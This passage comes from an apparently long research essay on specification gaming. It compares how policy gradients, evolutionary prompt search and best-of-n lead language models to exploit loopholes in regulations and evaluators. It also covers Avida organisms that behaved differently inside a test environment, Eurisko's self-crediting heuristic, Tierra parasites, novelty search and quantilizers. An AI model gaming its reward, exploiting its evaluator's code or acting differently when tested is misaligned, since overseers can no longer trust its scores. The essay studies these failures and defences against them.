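| Policy gradient | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Best-of-n | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |

The policy gradient found the most loopholes in real regulations. It was level with EvoPrompt on planted loopholes, and in the invented worlds both EvoPrompt and best-of-n found more. Liu and colleagues write that changing the model's weights produces exploration that the other searches "cannot match", which fits the results on real regulations but not the other two. They attribute the difference to the number of loopholes available, since planted cases concentrate on a few that every method soon finds, while real rules offer new ones after the first have closed.

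The policy gradient had other advantages. On real regulations, 91% of the strategies it found matched a known loophole, compared with 79% for EvoPrompt, and in a separate test its loopholes kept working for longer as the rules tightened. EvoPrompt's plans were rated the most severe but were usually less specific and less feasible, which Liu and colleagues attributed to invented details. In one social media environment, the policy gradient's best score was 25 times the best from repeated prompting.

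Three searches without a gradient still found between 43% and 61% of the loopholes, which is evidence that removing the gradient does not eliminate gaming. These results are weaker evidence of how much the gradient adds, because EvoPrompt differs from the policy gradient in two ways: it uses no gradient, and it never changes the model's weights. ES would have been a better comparison because it changes the weights without using a gradient. The percentages also measure how many distinct loopholes were found over a whole search, not how badly the final result serves the rule's purpose.

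Liu and colleagues also tried to reduce the share of loopholes the policy gradient found in three of the real environments. The most effective measure was lowering the sampling temperature to 0.3, which makes token sampling less random. This cut the share from 70% to 57%. The result supports the suspicion that greedy decoding helped ES in the conciseness experiment, since greedy decoding is the extreme case of low temperature.

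A KL penalty made only a marginal difference in these environments, although it had stopped the model trained with GRPO from writing nonsense. The original Qwen model would almost never answer a question with a meaningless symbol, so the penalty strongly discourages that exploit. But a plan that exploits a gap in a regulation is fluent and sensible, much like other plans the model would write, so the model can earn a high score with one while staying close to its original behavior.

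### Where a gradient helps and where it doesn't

The argument that gradients are to blame is strongest for scores that a program can differentiate. Suppose a neural network grades an image made of a million adjustable values and, because of a flaw in the network, changing any one value by 0.01 in the right direction raises the score by 0.00001. A single gradient calculation gives the right direction for all million values, and changing them all by 0.01 raises the score by 10. If each value moves by 0.01 in a random direction instead, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves up or down by about 0.01. The best of 1,000 such random changes would raise the score by only about 0.03.

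Removing the gradient can make gaming less likely in practice, even when the same exploit remains available. It helps most against exploits made of many tiny changes that each help a little. A blind search could still accumulate these changes over many generations, but it would need far more evaluations, and with a limited budget it might never find the exploit.

GRPO, like other policy-gradient methods, has no access to slopes of this kind, so it has to sample an exploit before it can learn from it. Its gradient then indicates which changes to billions of parameters would make that answer more likely. Measurements by Hoy and colleagues suggest how much this helps. On Countdown, GRPO moved the parameters about one eighty-seventh as far as ES did to reach nearly the same accuracy.

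A gradient does not help a search find an isolated exploit, such as the overflow in Feldt's landing simulator. If a random mutation finds one, a search that keeps its best candidate will retain it, but ES may lose it because it averages over its copies. Gradient-free methods therefore include both the searches most likely to keep a rare, fragile exploit and one of the least likely.

In essays published in 2022, the AI-safety researcher Alex Turner instead argued that a policy trained with reward differs fundamentally from a program that searches for the plan with the highest evaluation. Reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded actions, but it does not necessarily produce a policy that seeks reward. A program that searches over plans, by contrast, will choose a plan that exploits a flaw in its evaluator once it considers one, because such a plan gets the highest evaluation.

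The policy-gradient update supports part of this, because an action that the policy never samples contributes nothing to the update, however large its reward would have been. A policy could therefore train for a long time without learning to exploit an enormous loophole, as long as it never sampled it. A program that asks the same policy for 1,000 plans and carries out the one with the highest evaluation uses no gradient, but it selects directly for errors in the evaluator. On Turner's view, this program should be more prone to gaming the score than the policy-gradient training, which reverses the usual intuition about gradients.

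Under his argument, trained policies can still game the score, since any exploit they sample can be reinforced, as GRPO's nonsense symbols were. The degree of protection depends on how rare the exploit is. Over 60,000 draws, an answer with a probability of one in 10 million has a 0.6% chance of appearing, compared with over 99% for one with a probability of one in 10,000. But these probabilities are not fixed. A model that can read its evaluator's code may find an exploit on its first attempt that random sampling would almost never produce.

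## What happens when the fitness function, or selection itself, is removed?

Neural networks that learn without a loss function can still game the score used to evolve them. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved networks to tell food from poison, and these networks adjusted their own connections during life by a rule that did not measure error. Some of the best ones ignored the objects and exploited the fixed alternation of food and poison.

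### A learner with no loss, chosen by a search with a score

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, give the rule for a connection of strength w_ij that carries signals from neuron j to neuron i:

Δw_ij = η m_i a_i a_j

Here a_i and a_j are the activities of the two neurons, and η is a constant, 0.04. The factor m_i lies between −1 and 1 and comes from "modulatory" neurons. If m_i is always 1, the rule is ordinary Hebbian learning. If both neurons have an activity of 0.5, the connection strengthens by 0.01 when m_i is 1 and weakens by 0.01 when m_i is −1.

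This rule does not refer to food. Each network had two inputs that signalled reward and punishment, but its evolved wiring determined whether those signals reached the modulatory neurons and what they did there. For 20,000 generations, an evolutionary algorithm tested populations of 400 networks, scored each by the food it ate minus the poison, and bred mainly from the high scorers. Although the learner had no objective, the algorithm selected its wiring using an explicit one, so any regularity that raised the score could end up in the wiring, even if it had nothing to do with learning.

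The alternation exploit may have scored better than perfect learning. In the published design, each season has four items, two of them poisonous, and a network makes 120 choices in a lifetime of three summers and three winters. Even a learner with a perfect memory eats four poisonous items if it tries every item once, two in the first summer and two in the first winter. A network that relies on unbroken alternation makes at most one mistake, on the first item. If the early version of the experiment had the same numbers, selection would have favoured the exploit over the ability the researchers wanted.

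The published design shuffles the items every day, which removed most of the pattern. Each day still contains two foods and two poisons, so a network that kept count of what it had eaten could be correct up to about 67% of the time without recognising anything. Eating everything or nothing scores 50%, and the most successful networks had a median score of 94%, so counting alone cannot explain their performance. Ellefsen and colleagues also tested the final networks in 80 lifetimes, instead of the four used during evolution. More lifetimes protect against a lucky score, but they would not have exposed the alternation exploit if food and poison had alternated there too.

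The absence of a loss function protects a learner only if nobody chose the learner for its results, because a person who chooses among learners this way acts as an outer loop of selection. Suppose a researcher tries 50 loss-free learning rules that all have a true accuracy of 80%, tests each on 1,000 questions, and publishes the best. The scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, so the winner will typically score nearly 83%. If the benchmark also contains a loophole and one of the rules exploits it, the researcher will probably choose that rule.

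### Organisms that stopped copying themselves during a test

Avida, a system for studying evolution, can run without an explicit fitness function. Its organisms are short programs that copy themselves, and those that copy faster leave more descendants. Performing certain computational tasks makes an organism's code run faster, which speeds up its copying.

Charles Ofria used Avida to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates. Organisms can evolve both to copy themselves faster and to withstand mutations better, and he wanted to study only the second. Lehman and colleagues report that he tried to stop replication rates from improving by pausing the system whenever a mutation occurred, measuring the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleting the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

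Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating during the test. This required no foresight, because the screen deleted fast mutants that behaved normally in the test and left only those that happened to stall there. These outbred the rest of the population.

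He next gave the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as those in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because the organisms now performed the speed-enhancing tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. The test ran only when a mutation occurred, but the faster copying continued for generations. If the task increased copying by 20% per generation, the surviving half would make up for the lost half in about four generations, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07.

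Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and eliminating any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This left no separate test environment in which organisms could behave differently.

Avida had no explicit fitness function, but Ofria had a goal and used a test to decide which organisms survived. That was enough to make gaming possible. The test result was a proxy for the replication rate in the normal environment, and the organisms evolved so that the result no longer reflected that rate.

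The study he was working on, with Claus Wilke and three other colleagues, shows why he wanted to separate the two effects. At high mutation rates, slower replicators can win against faster ones, which the team called "survival of the flattest". Caltech, where some of the team worked, explained the result in terms of peaks in a fitness landscape. Fast replicators may occupy a high, narrow peak, where most mutations are harmful, while slower ones occupy a lower, flatter peak. Suppose the fast type makes three copies for every two made by the slow type, but mutations ruin half of the fast type's copies and only a tenth of the slow type's. The fast type then leaves 1.5 working copies for every 1.8 left by the slow type.

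Even when researchers supply a fitness function, evolution also selects for whatever survives copying. In early experiments on evolving computer programs, the programs filled up with code that did nothing. Lehman and colleagues explain that a random change to a program made mostly of such code is less likely to hit an important part, so its offspring more often work as well as the parent. The junk code did not improve the score, but it made the programs slow to run and hard to improve. In another experiment, organisms that could evolve their own mutation rates evolved to stop mutating. This helped them in the short run because most mutations are harmful, but it prevented further adaptation.

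### Parasites in a world without a target

Ray (1991) set out to "synthesize rather than simulate life" and gave the programs in his artificial world, Tierra, no target to reach. The programs shared a memory of about 60,000 instructions and took turns using the processor. When the memory was about 80% full, the system began to kill programs, starting with the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Variation came from random changes to instructions, especially during copying.

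In Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, a single mutation can produce the first parasite. The original program was 80 instructions long and used short patterns to mark its beginning, its end and its copying procedure. One changed bit could turn the marker for the copying procedure into a marker for the end. A program with this mutation measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only that much, so its offspring had no copying procedure. When the offspring called one, Tierra searched the nearby memory and found a neighbour's. Tierra prevented programs from overwriting one another but allowed them to read and run each other's code, so the offspring reproduced as a parasite by running its neighbour's instructions.

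Some programs evolved resistance to parasites, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Other programs captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves. These programs drove the parasites to extinction and gave rise to programs that could reproduce only in groups. Cheating programs only 27 instructions long then exploited the groups.

Ray wanted increasing diversity and complexity, and the parasites provided both, so they were not gaming a specification. He never specified a desired program, but he still influenced which programs survived by setting how long their turns were. If every program got an equal turn, shorter programs had an advantage because they finished copying sooner. He could also give longer programs longer turns, and in one run that favoured size, some programs grew beyond 23,000 instructions.

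He also suggested using evolution to optimise useful software. For that purpose, someone might rank Tierra's programs by length to find an efficient self-copier. The 45-instruction parasite would then rank well ahead of the original, but it would be an exploit because it could not copy itself when alone. A program from another run would satisfy either purpose. Its ancestor's copying loop used four working steps and two overhead steps for each instruction copied. The evolved loop repeated the working steps three times before each round of overhead, which reduced the total for every three instructions from 18 steps to 14.

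Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, from the late 1970s and early 1980s, had a score but maintained it internally. Eurisko used rules of thumb, called heuristics, to propose new ideas and new heuristics. Each heuristic had a numerical "worth", which depended on the discoveries credited to it and affected how much the program used it. One new heuristic, H59, soon reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that whenever Eurisko made a highly rated discovery, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

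The record of credit was a proxy for usefulness, and H59 could change the record without being useful. Ordinary safeguards were difficult to add because the heuristics could access Eurisko's code, including any code meant to restrain them. Lenat eventually made a small part of the program inaccessible to them. Eurisko had no gradient or external task score, but it favoured heuristics with high worth, which Lenat intended as a measure of usefulness.

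### Selecting for difference

Novelty search has no task objective and selects whatever is most different. Kenneth Stanley got the idea from an accident on Picbreeder, a website where people breed images by choosing which ones become parents. Lehman and colleagues recount that he was breeding variations on an alien face when he noticed that its eyes had moved down and looked like the wheels of a car. He soon had a good picture of a car, which he had never set out to make.

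Stanley and Joel Lehman published a full account of the method in 2011. The experimenter first decides how to describe a behaviour. For a robot in a maze, the description might be the point where the robot stops. The search compares each new behaviour, x, with the current population and with an archive of earlier behaviours, and calculates

novelty(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k,

where d₁ to d_k are the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours. Robots that stop where many others have stopped score poorly, and those that reach an unfamiliar place leave more offspring.

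Novelty search avoids a common problem with task scores. If a robot's score depends on its straight-line distance to the exit, a dead end beside the exit scores well, even though the correct route may first lead away from the exit. On a hard maze with this problem, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs. Selecting for closeness to the exit succeeded in three, no better than choosing parents at random, which succeeded in four.

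Novelty search can't game the task score, since that score doesn't affect which robots reproduce, but it can still find exploits. If a simulator bug let a robot pass through a wall, the robot would end up somewhere new and so leave many offspring. MAP-Elites similarly kept the robot that walked on its elbows because nothing else had filled its category.

The novelty measure is itself a proxy, usually for behaviours that a person would find interesting or useful. When Lehman and Stanley opened their maze to the space outside, robots could score as novel by wandering further away, and novelty search lost most of its advantage. A measure that recorded irrelevant details, such as the exact position of every joint, would be as easy to satisfy, because a robot could score well by twitching slightly differently each time.

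The food-and-poison experiment contained another measure that a useless network could satisfy. Ellefsen and colleagues rewarded networks for making different choices from the rest of the population, because without this reward their searches did not reliably produce networks that worked. They compared each network's decisions to eat or not with those of every other network and counted the differences. Once most of the population had learned to eat the food, a network that ate only the poison would differ from the majority on almost every decision, so it would get nearly the highest possible diversity score despite being the worst possible eater. The researchers also selected for performance and analysed only the best performer from each run, so such a network could survive in the population but would not have appeared in the results.

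A successful novelty search ends with a similar check on performance. In the maze, this check is whether any robot has reached the exit. If the final check is also a proxy, such as a test suite with gaps, the candidate chosen from the archive may pass only because of those gaps. Novelty search postpones selection on the task, but someone still has to make that selection before the result is useful.

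### Choosing at random from the top few per cent

Another approach keeps the score but limits how strongly the search optimizes it. In 2016 the AI-safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers, which use a score and a trusted distribution of candidates, such as the designs that competent engineers would normally produce. A quantilizer with q = 1% ranks the candidates in this distribution by score and picks at random from the top 1%, whereas a maximizer picks the highest-scoring one.

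This limits expected harm, even if nobody has said what the harm might be. Let γ(x) be the probability of candidate x under the trusted distribution. Apart from ties at the cut-off, the quantilizer chooses x with probability γ(x)/q if x is in the top fraction, and never otherwise. No candidate becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. So for any cost c that is never negative,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted distribution.

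With q = 1%, a quantilizer can raise the expected cost at most 100-fold. No other method with this guarantee for every possible cost function can have a higher expected score, because a quantilizer already gives the top candidates as much probability as the guarantee allows.

The table applies this to the two evaluators from the earlier calculations. One is exact except for exploits, which make up one candidate in 100,000, have no value and outscore everything else. The other adds an error to each candidate's value, and both values and errors follow a standard normal distribution.

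| Fraction q eligible | Chance of choosing an exploit | Expected value, rare exploits | Expected value, noisy scores | Average overstatement, noisy scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 1.75 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 2.66 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3.34 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 3.59 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| 0.001% | 100% | 0 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

Quantilizing protects well against exploits when they are rare. If a sample of a million candidates contains about ten exploits, a maximizer almost certainly picks one. A quantilizer with q = 1% picks at random from the top 10,000, so it has only a 0.1% chance of choosing an exploit. But when scores are noisy and there are no exploits, a smaller q increases the chosen candidate's true value and the amount by which its score overstates that value equally.

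Best-of-n has the same guarantee if n is no greater than 1/q, because a candidate has at most n chances to appear. Best-of-100 can raise the expected cost by a factor of at most 100, just like a quantilizer with q = 1%. If more computing power becomes available, people who use best-of-n may be tempted to increase n, which weakens the guarantee. A quantilizer with a fixed q can instead use a larger sample to locate the cut-off more accurately without selecting more strongly.

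The guarantee depends on the trusted distribution. Human lens designers would almost never propose a lens 20 metres thick, so a quantilizer drawing from their designs would be very unlikely to choose one. A capable language model with access to its evaluator's code may be a much worse source. In one set of Vesper's searches, a second agent flagged 7.8% of the strong model's programs as exploits. If exploits made up the same share of a trusted distribution and all scored in its top 10%, a quantilizer with q = 10% would choose an exploit 78% of the time.

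The limit also applies to each choice separately. If each choice has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, 1,000 independent choices have a 63% chance of causing at least one. Repeated selection can weaken the guarantee much faster. An evolutionary algorithm that keeps the top fifth of its candidates resembles a quantilizer with q = 20%. If the survivors reproduced equally and nothing mutated, one generation could make a harmful design at most five times as common, but ten generations could multiply its frequency by up to 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million.

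A quantilizer also gives up solutions that are rare in its trusted distribution. If one random creature in a billion can crawl, picking from the top 1% will almost always produce something that can't. Sims obtained crawling creatures by building on earlier successes over many generations, but a quantilizer can't do this and keep its guarantee.

### Copying by lottery

The strongest removal leaves only random drift, in which a lottery determines which candidates to copy. A short formula shows what this changes. Let w be the number of copies that a candidate can expect to leave, scaled so that the population average is 1. Let V be its true value and E the error in its score, so that the score is V + E. Ignoring mutation, one round of copying changes the averages by

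expected change in true value = Cov(w, V)

expected change in overstatement = Cov(w, E),

where Cov, the covariance, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. In a lottery, w is 1 for every candidate, so both covariances are zero. The score has no influence, and its errors can't systematically favour any candidate.

Without selection, an exploit can still take over a particular run by chance. If one of 300 candidates is an exploit and copying continues without mutation, the exploit has a 1 in 300 chance of eventually taking over, the same as every other candidate. Under selection on the score, it would almost certainly take over.

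The drawback of drift is that it brings no improvement. The expected true value stays where it started if there is no mutation, and a working design will probably get worse if there is, because nothing removes the damaged copies. The four maze runs that succeeded with random selection are not really an exception, since the experimenters checked whether each robot had reached the exit. Random selection can produce results if someone checks every candidate against the real goal, but that check is itself a form of selection.

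When the score is the only information about which candidates are good, none of these methods can improve candidates without increasing exposure to errors in the score. Novelty search can avoid selecting on a misleading task score, but it has to select on a measure of difference and eventually on success. Quantilizers let a designer choose how much potential improvement to give up for protection against those errors. In the example with noisy scores, a rule that uses only the score and favours higher scores increases true value and the score's overstatement of it equally.

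Some knowledge of a score's errors can help reduce gaming without removing selection. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded circle packings whose scores they knew to be impossible, and Ofria measured replication in the environment where the organisms evolved. Both approaches required knowledge that the original score did not contain.
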